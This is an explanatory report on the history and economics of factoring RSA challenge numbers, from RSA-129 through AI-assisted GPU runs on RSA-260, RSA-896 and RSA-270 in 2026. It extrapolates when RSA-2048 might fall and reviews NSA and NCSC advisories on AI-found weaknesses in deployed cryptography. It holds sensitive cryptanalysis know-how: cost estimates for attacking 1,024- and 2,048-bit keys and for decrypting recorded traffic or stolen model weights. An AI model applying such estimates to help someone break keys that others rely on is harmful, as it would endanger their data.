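| RSA-270 | 895 | November 2026 | NFS | not listed | GPUs |

A MIPS-year is a year's work by a computer that executes a million instructions per second. A core-year is a year's work by one processor core, and a GPU-year is a year's work by one graphics processor.

### Volunteers and university clusters, 1994 to 2020

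RSA-129 is older than the official challenge. The inventors of RSA used it to encrypt the message "The Magic Words are Squeamish Ossifrage" for a *Scientific American* column in 1977. One of them, Ron Rivest, estimated then that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years. It was factored only 17 years later, mainly because Pomerance had invented the quadratic sieve. More than 600 volunteers collected smooth numbers for about six months on machines that included two fax machines, and a supercomputer at Bell Labs solved the matrix.

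The 1999 factorisation of RSA-155 mattered more in practice, because many keys in use then were also 512 bits long. *Integer Factoring Records*, a list kept by the French computing laboratory LORIA, gives the next records as RSA-576 in 2003, RSA-200 in 2005 and RSA-768 in 2009. The last of these stood for ten years. In 2018, nine years after RSA-768 was factored, Boudot and colleagues bought a $2,000 network switch that came with a 768-bit RSA key by default.

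The same group ended the ten-year gap with RSA-240. They spent about 76 of their roughly 1,000 core-years choosing the polynomials, which took only 12 days because they spread the search over many clusters. Less than three months later they factored RSA-250. Sieving took 2,450 core-years and the matrix step took 250, according to their announcement, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). According to *New record set for cryptographic challenge*, the machines belonged to research groups, universities and national computing centres in France, Germany and the United States. RSA-250 remained the record for six and a half years.

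### RSA-260

On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X with the words "divides RSA-260". By the next day, Gudipati had added the larger factor to an online collection of notable primes (*50286...78379 (130-digits)*, 2026).

At first, Lu said almost nothing about his method except that he had used "good old paper and pencil". Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported conflicting accounts of whether Cognition's AI agent, Devin, had helped. The magazine guessed that Lu had tried primes at random until one divided the number, which could not have worked because there are more than 10^127 primes with 130 digits.

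Lu published a technical account six days later, and it describes a run of the ordinary number field sieve. As kjfriedo, in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, reports on the Czech site Root.cz, Lu used a heavily optimised version of CADO-NFS, the open-source program behind the 2019 and 2020 records, and ran the expensive stages on GPUs. Devin agents helped to write and tune the code. The whole job took about 4,900 GPU-days:

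- 643 for choosing the polynomials;
- 3,813 for sieving;
- 467 for the matrix.

Lu put the equivalent cost at about $414,000, which works out at $3.50 per GPU-hour. The main computation took about two weeks.

Cognition paid much less than that. Readers on Hacker News quoted Lu's statement that the run had "no marginal cost", since it used spare or fragmented computing time that nothing else could use. One reader objected that a busy processor draws more power than an idle one and needs more cooling. That is true, but if each GPU drew one kilowatt, cooling included, the electricity would have cost only about $12,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. An attacker who has to rent GPUs would pay about $414,000, while one who already owns an idle data centre would pay closer to the cost of the electricity.

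The sieving produced 13.85 billion smooth pairs, of which 8.3 billion were distinct. After filtering, the matrix had about 656 million rows and 98.4 billion nonzero entries, or 150 per row. Storing only the positions of those entries, at four bytes each, takes about 390 gigabytes, several times the memory of an Nvidia H100. Unlike sieving, solving a matrix this large takes many GPUs that can exchange data quickly.

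Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on RSA-250, told Scientific American that he would have expected RSA-260 to take roughly three times as much computation, or about 8,000 core-years. According to kjfriedo, Lu estimates that he cut the practical cost of sieving about tenfold compared with the best publicly known work. He also stresses that he found no new mathematical attack. The gain lowers an attacker's costs but doesn't change the L-formula.

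### RSA-896 and RSA-270

The RSA-260 record lasted 16 days. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two 135-digit factors of an 896-bit challenge number, which Weis factored with Anthropic's model Claude. Weis works at Anthropic, and *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) notes that he used idle GPUs.

*Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of Weis's post, reports that Claude factored RSA-896 in ten days, using about 30 GPU-years on up to 2,048 GPUs. Claude adapted CADO-NFS to run on GPUs and managed the computation as low-priority jobs that filled gaps between Anthropic's regular work. If all 2,048 GPUs had worked for the full ten days, they would have supplied 56 GPU-years, so on average about 1,100 were busy. At Lu's price per GPU-hour, 30 GPU-years would cost about $920,000.

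Weis said that this work had not made the number field sieve meaningfully faster and did not affect the security of RSA-2048. But he considered 1,024-bit keys vulnerable to many organisations with data-centre fleets of GPUs. This is consistent with the formula, which gives about 30 times as much computation for a 1,024-bit number as for RSA-896, or about 900 GPU-years. A fleet of 2,048 GPUs could do that in a little over five months, for about $28 million at Lu's price, if the matrix stage scaled as well as the formula assumes. Kovacs (2026) reported in November, in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, that the agents had found a cheaper way to factor such keys, so the price may already be lower.

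Lu factored RSA-270 in the same month. Like RSA-896, it has 270 digits, but it is one bit shorter, so factoring it did not set a record. *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks factoring records, dates the result to November 2026 and has verified that the factors multiply to RSA-270. The site lists no cost. The formula puts the work within 5 percent of that for RSA-896, but Lu's actual bill could differ considerably, depending on his GPUs and how much he had improved his program since September.

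### Why the units don't compare

The table reports work in different units, so its figures can't be compared directly. RSA-129 took 5,000 MIPS-years and RSA-250 took 2,700 core-years, but RSA-250 was by far the larger job. A 2.1 GHz core that completes one instruction per clock cycle executes 2,100 million instructions per second, so at that rate RSA-129 needed only about 2.4 modern core-years. This conversion is rough because sieving spends much of its time waiting for data from scattered memory locations, and memory has not sped up as much as processors have.

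Core-years from different decades are also not directly comparable. RSA-240 should take 2.2 times as much computation as RSA-768, according to the formula with o(1) set to zero. But Boudot and colleagues used about half as many core-years as the RSA-768 team, so a core-year in 2019 achieved more than four times as much as one in 2009.

Faster cores account for only part of this. Boudot and colleagues also solved a 795-bit discrete logarithm, a related problem that takes the number field sieve a very similar amount of time. On similar hardware, their search for smooth pairs took 25 percent less time than the search in the 768-bit record of 2016, although by the formula it should have taken more than twice as long. Better software and parameters had therefore made that stage about three times as efficient in three years.

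The number of core-years also depends on whether one counts physical cores or threads. The Xeon Gold 6130 has 16 physical cores, but each can run two threads at once, so the operating system lists 32. Boudot and colleagues count physical cores. Counting threads would double the number of core-years for the same run.

GPU-years vary even more. Heinrichs and Januszewski timed their quadratic sieve on RSA-100 on several Nvidia processors:

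| Processor | Time for RSA-100 | Compared with the H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano (small, low-power) | 39 min 56 s | 47 times as long |
| TITAN RTX | 3 min 39 s | 4.3 times |
| A100 (data centre) | 2 min 20 s | 2.7 times |
| RTX 5070 Ti (consumer) | 1 min 25 s | 1.7 times |
| H100 (data centre) | 51 s | 1 |

On this task, 30 GPU-years on H100s would be 82 GPU-years on A100s. The number field sieve uses memory differently, so its ratios between GPUs would be different. Lu's 13.5 GPU-years and Weis's 30 are directly comparable only if they used similar GPUs.

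Core-years can't be converted to GPU-years at a fixed rate. Dividing the core-years Thomé expected RSA-260 to take by Lu's 13.5 GPU-years gives about 600 core-years per GPU-year, but that ratio reflects both faster hardware and several months of software engineering, so it would be wrong for a different program or even an earlier version of Lu's.

### The formula against the measurements

RSA-240 and RSA-250 provide an unusually well-controlled test of the formula, because the same people factored both within three months, using the same program, similar parameters and the same reference processor. With o(1) set to zero, the formula predicts that RSA-250 takes 2.7 times as much computation as RSA-240. The reported computation rose by the same factor, from about 1,000 core-years to about 2,700.

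The formula and the measured ratio agree a little less closely than they seem to. The RSA-250 total covers only the sieving and the matrix, while the RSA-240 total apparently also includes 76 core-years for choosing the polynomials. Without those 76 core-years, the measured ratio rises to about 2.9. *Is RSA broken?* lists RSA-240 at about 900 core-years, which would make the ratio 3. The formula is still within about 10 percent of the measurement.

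The factorisations of RSA-240 and RSA-250 also provide some evidence about o(1). Keeping only the largest part of Le Gluher and colleagues' correction would predict a factor of about 3.8 between them, well above any of the measured ratios. Setting o(1) to zero fits better.

The formula predicts a 2.6-fold increase between the two September records, and the reported GPU-years rose 2.2-fold. These are reasonably close, but Lu and Weis used different adaptations of CADO-NFS and perhaps different GPUs. A difference in hardware alone could easily have produced a ratio of 1 or 5, so this pair is a weak test of the formula.

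The formula is inaccurate when the factoring method changes. The quadratic sieve's formula for RSA-129 and the number field sieve's for RSA-155 together predict about a 29-fold increase in computation, but the estimated computation rose only from 5,000 to 8,000 MIPS-years. The number field sieve's sevenfold saving on the 130-digit number in 1996 accounts for some of the discrepancy, and five years of software improvements probably explain much of the rest.

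All the close agreement comes from a narrow range of sizes. RSA-240 and RSA-896 are only 101 bits apart. The formula's estimate of the computation required rises by a factor of about 18 between them, and by a factor of about 35 billion from RSA-896 to a 2,048-bit key.

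## How far is RSA-2048 from the record?

Multiplying Weis's 30 GPU-years for RSA-896 by the formula's factor of 35 billion (2^35) gives about a trillion GPU-years for RSA-2048. A million GPUs would need about a million years. At Lu's price of $3.50 per GPU-hour, the computation would cost about $32 quadrillion, more than 200 times what the world economy produces in a year.

*Is RSA broken?* gives the same estimate but describes it as an order-of-magnitude ratio, not a hardware forecast. If the price of computing keeps halving at a steady rate, a tenfold error in the cost of factoring RSA-2048 moves the estimated date by only about 3.3 halving periods.

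### From GPU-years to dates

Suppose an attacker can pay for a million of today's GPUs for a year. That costs about $31 billion at Lu's price, so only a state or a very large company could afford it. Factoring RSA-2048 now costs about a million (2^20) times more than that, so the cost would have to halve 20 times to come within this attacker's budget. If it halves every year, that takes until about 2046. If it halves every six months, it takes until about 2036. If it never falls, factoring RSA-2048 would take the same million GPUs about a million years.

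The table gives the number of years until each key length comes within the same budget.

| Key length in bits | GPU-years today | Cost halves every 6 months | Every year | Every 1.7 years | Every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,536 | 90 million | 3 | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| 2,048 | 10^12 | 10 | 20 | 34 | 50 |
| 3,072 | 4 × 10^18 | 21 | 42 | 71 | 105 |
| 4,096 | 9 × 10^23 | 30 | 60 | 101 | 149 |

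Starting early doesn't help the attacker much. If the cost of computing halves every year, an attacker who started today and continually replaced the whole fleet of computers would finish in about 19 and a half years. One who waited 20 years and then ran the one-year job would finish only a year and a half later, and would pay for one year of computing instead of nineteen.

A smaller budget makes more difference. RAND assumes a budget of $1 billion for its most capable class of attacker. That buys about 33,000 GPU-years, so the attacker needs 25 halvings.

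### What the growth of AI hardware supports

For a fixed budget, the relevant trend is the growth in computing per dollar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, calculates that AI chips' performance per dollar has risen by about 49 percent a year since 2023, after inflation. This means it doubles every 1.7 years, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. At this rate, factoring RSA-2048 would fit within the $31 billion budget in about 34 years, around 2060. The confidence interval for the doubling time gives a range of 28 to 46 years.

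Three years of data are a weak basis for such a long forecast, and the growth was uneven. Chips bought in 2024 were 23 percent better per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 were 91 percent better than those bought in 2024. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports a slower trend since the early 2010s, with a doubling time of about 2.5 years, which would move the date to the 2070s.

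These figures are also theoretical peak arithmetic speeds. Sieving depends heavily on memory, so it may gain less from a new chip than an AI model does.

Total computing capacity has grown faster than performance per dollar because companies have also spent more. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. An attacker whose fleet grew that fast would close the gap in 15 years.

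But that growth can't continue for 15 years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, drawing over 10 gigawatts. Together they would take about 70,000 years to factor RSA-2048. If the stock grew a millionfold in 15 years, it would draw more than 200 terawatts, even if energy efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years, as Epoch AI says it has. The world now generates about 3.4 terawatts of electricity on average.

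So hardware alone supports a halving time closer to two years than to one. For the cost to halve every year, software would also have to become about 34 percent more efficient each year. Software has improved that fast at times. One stage of the number field sieve became about three times as efficient between 2016 and 2019, and Lu estimates that he cut the cost of sieving tenfold. But much of Lu's improvement was a one-time gain from moving the work to GPUs, and the yearly halving would have to last for two decades. For the cost to halve every six months, software would have to become 2.7 times as efficient every year, and nothing in the record suggests that anyone could sustain that.

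### What the scaling leaves out

The o(1) term could change the estimate more than anything else in the formula. Keeping only the largest part of Le Gluher and colleagues' correction raises the ratio of the work needed to factor RSA-2048 to that for RSA-896 from 2^35 to 2^46. This adds 11 halvings, or about 19 years at the recent hardware trend. Keeping the next part as well brings the ratio back to about 2^35. The measured computing times for RSA-240 and RSA-250 fit the lower ratio better, but those two numbers differ in length by only 34 bits.

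In November 2026 Google Research published six AI-generated mathematics papers. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) quotes Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, who said the papers prove the formula for the number field sieve's running time without unproven assumptions and leave the basis for recommended key lengths unchanged. Such a proof describes how the cost grows for very large numbers, so it doesn't give the value of o(1) at 2,048 bits.

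The formula can be checked against an estimate for a 1,024-bit key, which is closer to the record than RSA-2048. Cryptographers at Google DeepMind, the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria estimate that factoring such a key would take 500,000 to a million core-years, according to SecurityLab's *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (2026). Scaling up from RSA-250 with the formula gives about 540,000 core-years, which is within that range. The agreement is reassuring but not strong evidence, because nobody has done the computation and the cryptographers may have scaled up from the same records.

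Memory is a more practical problem. In the analysis behind the formula, the number of primes that the sieve uses grows as the square root of the total computation. That number would grow about 190,000-fold from RSA-896 to RSA-2048, so a one-gigabyte table of primes for RSA-896 would become a 190-terabyte table for RSA-2048. No single GPU could hold it. An attacker would have to spread the table over many chips or use fewer primes than the formula assumes, and either choice would add to the work.

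The matrix grows in the same proportion, from 656 million rows for RSA-260 in Lu's computation to about 200 trillion for RSA-2048. With 150 nonzero entries per row and six bytes per entry, the positions of those entries alone would fill about 180 petabytes, the memory of more than two million H100s. An attacker could shrink the matrix by collecting extra smooth pairs, but that would take more sieving.

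Unlike sieving, the matrix stage is also hard to divide among separate machines. The usual methods repeatedly multiply the matrix by a vector, and each multiplication needs the previous result. The machines therefore have to exchange data after every step, and a slow connection delays all of them. *Integer factorization records*, an online encyclopedia article, describes a 210-digit factorisation from 2013 and 2014 in which the sieving used $7,600 worth of rented time on Amazon computers. The matrix stage then took four months on a single two-processor machine.

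AI companies are building the kind of site that the matrix stage needs. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024 and reached the equivalent of 300,000 H100s in June 2025. If the trend has held, the largest site now has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. But the matrix stage took only about a tenth of the computation for both RSA-250 and RSA-260, and nobody knows whether its share would stay that small with a matrix 300,000 times as large.

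Today's chips would need too much electricity to factor RSA-2048. A chip draws about a kilowatt at full load, and Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* notes that a data centre draws roughly twice as much as its chips. At that rate, a trillion GPU-years would use about 600 years of the world's current electricity generation. Cook (2025), in *Time needed to factor large integers*, makes the weaker claim that factoring a 2,048-bit key would take more energy than the world produces in a year.

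The need for electricity could also delay the attack. Suppose performance per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years, but energy efficiency doubles only every 2.7 years. By 2060 the hardware to factor RSA-2048 would fit within the $31 billion budget, but it would draw about 340 gigawatts, a tenth of the world's present average electricity generation.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of 1 to 2.5 million H100s at the end of 2025, so a million-GPU job would occupy between 40 percent and all of a leading laboratory's fleet for a year. The owner could not use those chips to train models or sell access to them during that time. Lu and Weis avoided this problem by using idle GPUs. That works for sieving, which can stop and restart at any time, but the matrix stage needs many linked chips at once for long periods. A state that wanted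 a rival's weights badly enough might give up a year of other work to read what one RSA key protects, but it would have to compare the cost with that of bribing an employee.

### Official key strengths

BlueKrypt's *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*, a website that collects official figures, lists NIST's strength ratings as 80 bits for RSA-1024, 112 for RSA-2048 and 128 for RSA-3072. NIST accepts 112-bit strength until 2030 and requires 128 bits after that. The date is a safety margin, not a prediction that somebody will factor RSA-2048 that year. Even if the cost halved every year, an attacker with $31 billion a year would still fall short by a factor of about 2^16.

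Other organizations set different minimum RSA lengths. For periods that include 2026, Giry's comparison (2020) lists 2,048 bits from the French agency ANSSI, 3,000 from the German agency BSI and 3,072 from the European project ECRYPT. All three call for 128-bit symmetric keys, so they disagree only about the RSA length to use with them.

Cook's rating of 74 bits for an 862-bit key such as RSA-260 comes from tables like these and not from the computation that Lu ran. Cook assumed that strength is proportional to

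x^(1/3) × (ln x)^(2/3), where x = ln N,

which is the part of the formula that varies with key length. He divided five published strengths by this quantity and got ratios between 2.48 and 2.66, then settled on 2.55. For an 862-bit number the quantity is 29.0, and 2.55 × 29.0 is 74. Setting o(1) to zero amounts to using a ratio of 2.77, which gives 80 bits. Cook points out that all five published strengths are multiples of 4, so somebody probably rounded them.

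Factoring RSA-250 took 2,700 core-years at 2.1 GHz, or about 2^67 clock cycles. The last column below is this measured figure scaled up by the formula.

| Key length in bits | Cook's ratio | NIST | Formula, o(1) = 0 | Clock cycles, scaled from RSA-250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 862 | 74 | – | 80 | 2^69 |
| 1,024 | 80 | 80 | 87 | 2^75 |
| 2,048 | 107 | 112 | 117 | 2^105 |
| 3,072 | 127 | 128 | 139 | 2^127 |

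The columns differ because they use different units of work. Testing one cipher key takes many clock cycles. If RSA-260 had been as hard as trying 2^74 keys, each of Lu's GPUs would have had to do the equivalent of testing 44 trillion keys per second. A GPU can do only about that many simple operations per second, and testing one AES key takes hundreds of them. So on this hardware an 862-bit RSA key is considerably weaker than a 74-bit cipher key, and the official figure of 112 bits probably overstates the strength of RSA-2048 in the same way.

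The choice of column hardly affects the date for RSA-2048, because the date depends on the difference between rows, which is nearly the same in each column up to 2,048 bits. The columns differ more for longer keys. RSA-3072 is about 65,000 times as hard to break as RSA-2048 by NIST's ratings, but about four million times as hard by the formula.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Rivest estimated that factoring a number like RSA-129 would take 40 quadrillion years. That was far too high, mostly because factoring methods changed. Pomerance recalls that people could barely factor hard 20-digit numbers in 1970, that factoring 50-digit numbers was becoming commonplace by 1980, and that the quadratic sieve's record was 116 digits in 1990. A million years for RSA-2048 is the same kind of estimate, and another change of method could make it wrong too.

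Later forecasts have mostly erred in the other direction. Around 2000, the cryptographers Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul published a method for choosing key lengths. It assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for factoring every 18 months, on top of gains from faster hardware. For 2026, Giry's comparison gives their minimum key length as 1,792 or 2,236 bits, depending on how one compares costs. Lenstra's later update gives 1,569 or 1,855 bits. The record is 896 bits, and by the formula even a 1,569-bit key would take about 170 million GPU-years to factor. Recommended key lengths should be well above the record for safety, but the gap is also wide because algorithms improved much less than Lenstra and Verheul assumed.

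An international team factored RSA-768 in 2009. Extrapolating from the records of 1999, 2005 and 2009, the team expected 1,024-bit keys to become similarly vulnerable within a decade, according to ScienceBlog's *New record in the area of prime number decomposition*. Ten years later the record was 795 bits, and nobody has yet published the factors of a 1,024-bit challenge number.

A simpler rule has done better. *Determining Strengths For Public Keys Used For Exchanging Symmetric Keys* (Orman and Hoffman, 2004) starts from a 1996 recommendation of 90-bit strength and adds two-thirds of a bit per year, which assumes that an attacker's capacity doubles every 18 months. The rule reaches 112 bits in 2029, a year before NIST's table drops that strength.

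The factoring records have advanced at almost exactly the same average pace. By the formula, RSA-896 is about 2^18 times as hard as RSA-155, factored 27 years earlier, which is a gain of two-thirds of a bit per year. More than two-thirds of that gain came in the first ten years. If the average holds, RSA-2048 will become a record-sized project around 2080. An attacker with $31 billion can already pay for about 2^15 times as much computation as RSA-896 took, and at the same pace would reach RSA-2048 in about 2057.

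## Could a mathematical discovery end the protection early?

The estimates of when RSA-2048 will come within a $31 billion budget, from 2036 to the 2070s, assume that attackers keep using the number field sieve. A faster method would bring those dates forward, and mathematicians have found one before. By the formulas, the switch from the quadratic sieve to the number field sieve made a 2,048-bit number about 800 million times (2^29.5) cheaper to factor. If performance per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years, hardware improvements would take about 50 years to cut the cost as much. Factoring RSA-2048 now costs 2^20 times the $31 billion budget, so another improvement as large as that switch would be more than enough to bring it within reach.

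The last improvement came with years of warning. Pollard proposed the idea in 1988, but the method did not take the record for factoring general numbers until 1996. A company could have moved to longer keys in the meantime, but they would not have protected files that somebody had already copied.

### The collapse of a related problem in 2013

Progress was much faster on a related problem, the discrete logarithm problem, which involves finding x from g and g^x in some number system. When the system is the whole numbers modulo a large prime, this is about as hard as factoring. Some cryptographers also built cryptosystems on fields of small characteristic, whose elements are polynomials with coefficients from a very small set, such as 0 and 1.

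In 1984 Coppersmith published a method for fields of this kind with a = 1/3 in L-notation, and nobody lowered that value for 29 years. In February 2013 Antoine Joux lowered it to about 1/4. By June, Joux, Razvan Barbulescu, Pierrick Gaudry and Emmanuel Thomé had a quasi-polynomial method, whose running time for an n-bit field is n raised to a power that grows only like log n. For large enough n, this is faster than any method with a above zero. The record for these fields rose from 923 bits in June 2012 to 6,168 bits in May 2013.

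The new methods don't have to search for smooth objects, because they can manufacture them. With coefficients counted modulo 5, for example,

x⁵ − x = x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4),

so this polynomial always splits into the smallest possible pieces. Putting other expressions in place of x gives more products of the same kind. Nobody has published a comparable identity that supplies the smooth whole numbers needed to factor an RSA key. Gaudry and Thomé would have been well placed to notice one, and they still used the number field sieve when they helped to factor RSA-240 and RSA-250 years later.

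Early assessments underestimated the damage. One elliptic-curve system that depended on a small-characteristic field was rated at 128 bits, and the first detailed analysis concluded that the new methods did not affect it. Robert Granger, Thorsten Kleinjung and Jens Zumbrägel then improved the methods and, in *Breaking "128-bit Secure" Supersingular Binary Curves* (2014), estimated the system's strength at about 59 bits, which reduced the work needed to break it by a factor of about 2^69.

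### What three decades without a faster sieve are worth

The number field sieve's exponent a has been 1/3 since the early 1990s, slightly longer than the 29 years that Coppersmith's exponent lasted. The constant c has barely moved from 1.923. Reducing the work of factoring a 2,048-bit number by a factor of 2^20 through c alone would require lowering c to about 1.59, if each step took as much computation as it does now.

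A version with c of about 1.53 already exists, but it works only for numbers of a special form. In 2012 a team used it to factor 2^1061 − 1, which is 165 bits longer than RSA-896. Properly generated RSA keys come from random primes and don't have that form.

In the 49 years since RSA appeared, the exponent a has dropped once for factoring. If such drops came at random at that rate, the chance of another within 20 years would be about one in three. This estimate is crude because a single event is very weak evidence for a rate. A new exponent might also save too little work at 2,048 bits to matter. The estimate also assumes that the effort going into the problem stays about the same, which no longer looks right.

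### Claude's attack on HAWK

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic described a mathematical attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that resist quantum computers. Its model Claude Mythos Preview had found the attack while working with one researcher. The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength, which is measured in bits. Halving a 128-bit strength, for example, would leave 64 bits and divide the work an attack needs by 2^64. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, before anybody had deployed it.

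Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding this attack. Claude found it in 60 hours, using about $100,000 worth of computing, a quarter of what Lu's factorisation of RSA-260 would have cost at rental prices. An attacker who spent $31 billion on GPUs would still be a million times short of factoring RSA-2048. The same money would pay for about 310,000 searches like the one that broke HAWK. Most of them might find nothing, but a rational attacker would surely spend some of the money looking for a better method before buying that many GPUs.

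We can't infer much about RSA from HAWK, because new schemes often fail and factoring has had far more scrutiny. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, another candidate for a post-quantum standard, with an attack that took about an hour on one processor core. SIKE had been public for nearly five years, and they broke it without AI.

### What governments and companies have confirmed

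The announcements of December 2026 were more worrying because they concerned cryptography already in use. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems, which handle classified information, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the agency's explanation that AI companies had told the government about new findings affecting the security of some cryptography now in use.

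The NSA and two other US agencies issued a joint statement the same day. After consulting the companies, they assessed that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. They also pointed out that the newest models could solve previously unsolved mathematical problems. Sabin (2026) noted in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the NSA named neither the companies nor the algorithms.

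Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the discovery a day later. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He said the NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

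On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, were not an immediate threat to the public, and had nothing to do with Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, the mathematics behind those standards. They are withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries.

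If two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, a third laboratory with similar models could probably do so too. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

The official reassurances are also less comforting for owners of model weights than for bank customers. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and said it would remain "the domain of national security". But states are the attackers most likely to record a company's encrypted traffic, and they can store it until they are able to decrypt it.

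### Is RSA affected?

No government or company has publicly said which algorithms have the weaknesses. The most specific report comes from the security writer Bruce Schneier. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), a source Schneier considers reliable told him that P-256, a very widely used elliptic curve, was broken. Schneier added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They often call an algorithm broken if any attack takes less work than the design intended, even if the attack still needs too much computation to run.

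Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography libraries of the Go programming language, reached a similar conclusion from the published text. The NSA told operators to look for algorithms missing from its approved lists, and gave examples:

- elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521;
- the signature scheme EdDSA;
- older forms of key exchange;
- pairing-based cryptography.

Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, reads this as a warning about 256-bit elliptic curves, which he thinks are probably broken or much weaker than people believed. He also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the NSA mentioned no advance in quantum hardware. RSA is not among the examples, and he thinks it "might" be fine as an interim solution.

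Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the NSA had not approved any of the listed algorithms for national security systems, and did not say that anyone had broken or weakened them. The agency could therefore have written the same examples without any new discovery. RSA's absence from the examples is also weak evidence, because the NSA's older approved list requires RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. RSA-2048 is therefore unapproved too, even though the examples don't mention it.

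The NSA's advice on replacements is better evidence. For systems that cannot yet use post-quantum methods, it recommends 3,072-bit RSA or the curve P-384 for root keys, and it accepts that some older systems may need 2,048-bit RSA. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin takes this advice to suggest that AI systems have made no progress on factoring, which he says people have studied for about 350 years (*The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms*, SMBlog, 2026). It would be odd for the NSA to recommend RSA after learning of a practical attack on it.

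But root keys sign certificates and don't encrypt anything. If somebody learns to factor a root key in 2035, a company that replaced the key in 2030 has lost nothing. However, an attacker who copied a wrapped AES key in 2026 could read it in 2035, whatever the company did in the meantime. So the NSA could reasonably consider RSA-2048 good enough for a few more years of signatures while seriously doubting that it can protect long-term secrets.

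The most alarming advice comes from Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who said that Cloudflare had received a briefing. Tsai quotes his post: "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography." Prince knows more than Valsorda or Bellovin, who were interpreting public documents. But his sentence reads like an answer about which systems to upgrade, and a company moving to post-quantum cryptography has to replace both RSA and elliptic curve cryptography anyway, because quantum computers threaten them both. Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, notes that the NSA has not confirmed Valsorda's reading either.

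The public evidence therefore suggests a weakness in elliptic curves more than in RSA, but it consists of one second-hand tip and several interpretations of the same few pages. A weakness in one would not necessarily affect the other. The sieves used to factor RSA keys rely on whole numbers that break up into small primes, and points on a typical elliptic curve have no known equivalent. The best published attack on a 256-bit curve therefore still takes about 2^128 steps, while a 256-bit RSA key is trivial to factor.

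A mathematical discovery that broke elliptic-curve cryptography but left factoring hard would put recorded network traffic in more danger than RSA-wrapped files. Most connections that don't yet use ML-KEM set up their keys with 256-bit elliptic curves, so if a company sent its weights over such a connection, anyone who recorded the traffic could decrypt them.

### The reported limits on research

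The public may hear less about future discoveries. The NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on AI companies' cryptography research, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in a Reuters story of 6 December, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The possible rules include security clearances for sensitive work and limits on commercial users' ability to use AI to find weaknesses, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. The NSA might also see significant findings first.

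Some of the research has apparently stopped already. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relays Reuters' report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such work. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) adds, from the same story, that Anthropic's research has been on hold since October, that Google's nearly stopped in November, and that all three companies paused at the NSA's request. Soghoian describes the pause more strongly, as a shutdown that the NSA imposed.

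The case for restrictions is that a published attack helps everybody who has stored other people's ciphertext, and nobody can re-encrypt those copies. But *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry representatives and independent experts said controls would hurt national security. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom Anthropic and OpenAI cite, argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The two companies found weaknesses independently, which supports her argument. A pause in American laboratories would slow the defenders who depend on published results, while a foreign state could continue in secret.

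Soghoian also asks whether the NSA knew of the weaknesses before the companies found them. Only people with access to classified information can answer that. The agency knew about differential cryptanalysis long before outside researchers published it, so the possibility isn't far-fetched.

### What this does to the published cost curve

None of this changes the cost of running the number field sieve, so the estimate of a trillion GPU-years for RSA-2048 is no more or less reliable than it was in November. The assumption that nobody has a better method is weaker. Until recently, each year without a published advance in factoring was some evidence that no advance existed, because academic researchers had good reason to announce one. If the laboratories with the strongest models stop looking, or have to take their findings to the NSA first, a lack of publications becomes much weaker evidence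 that no better method exists.

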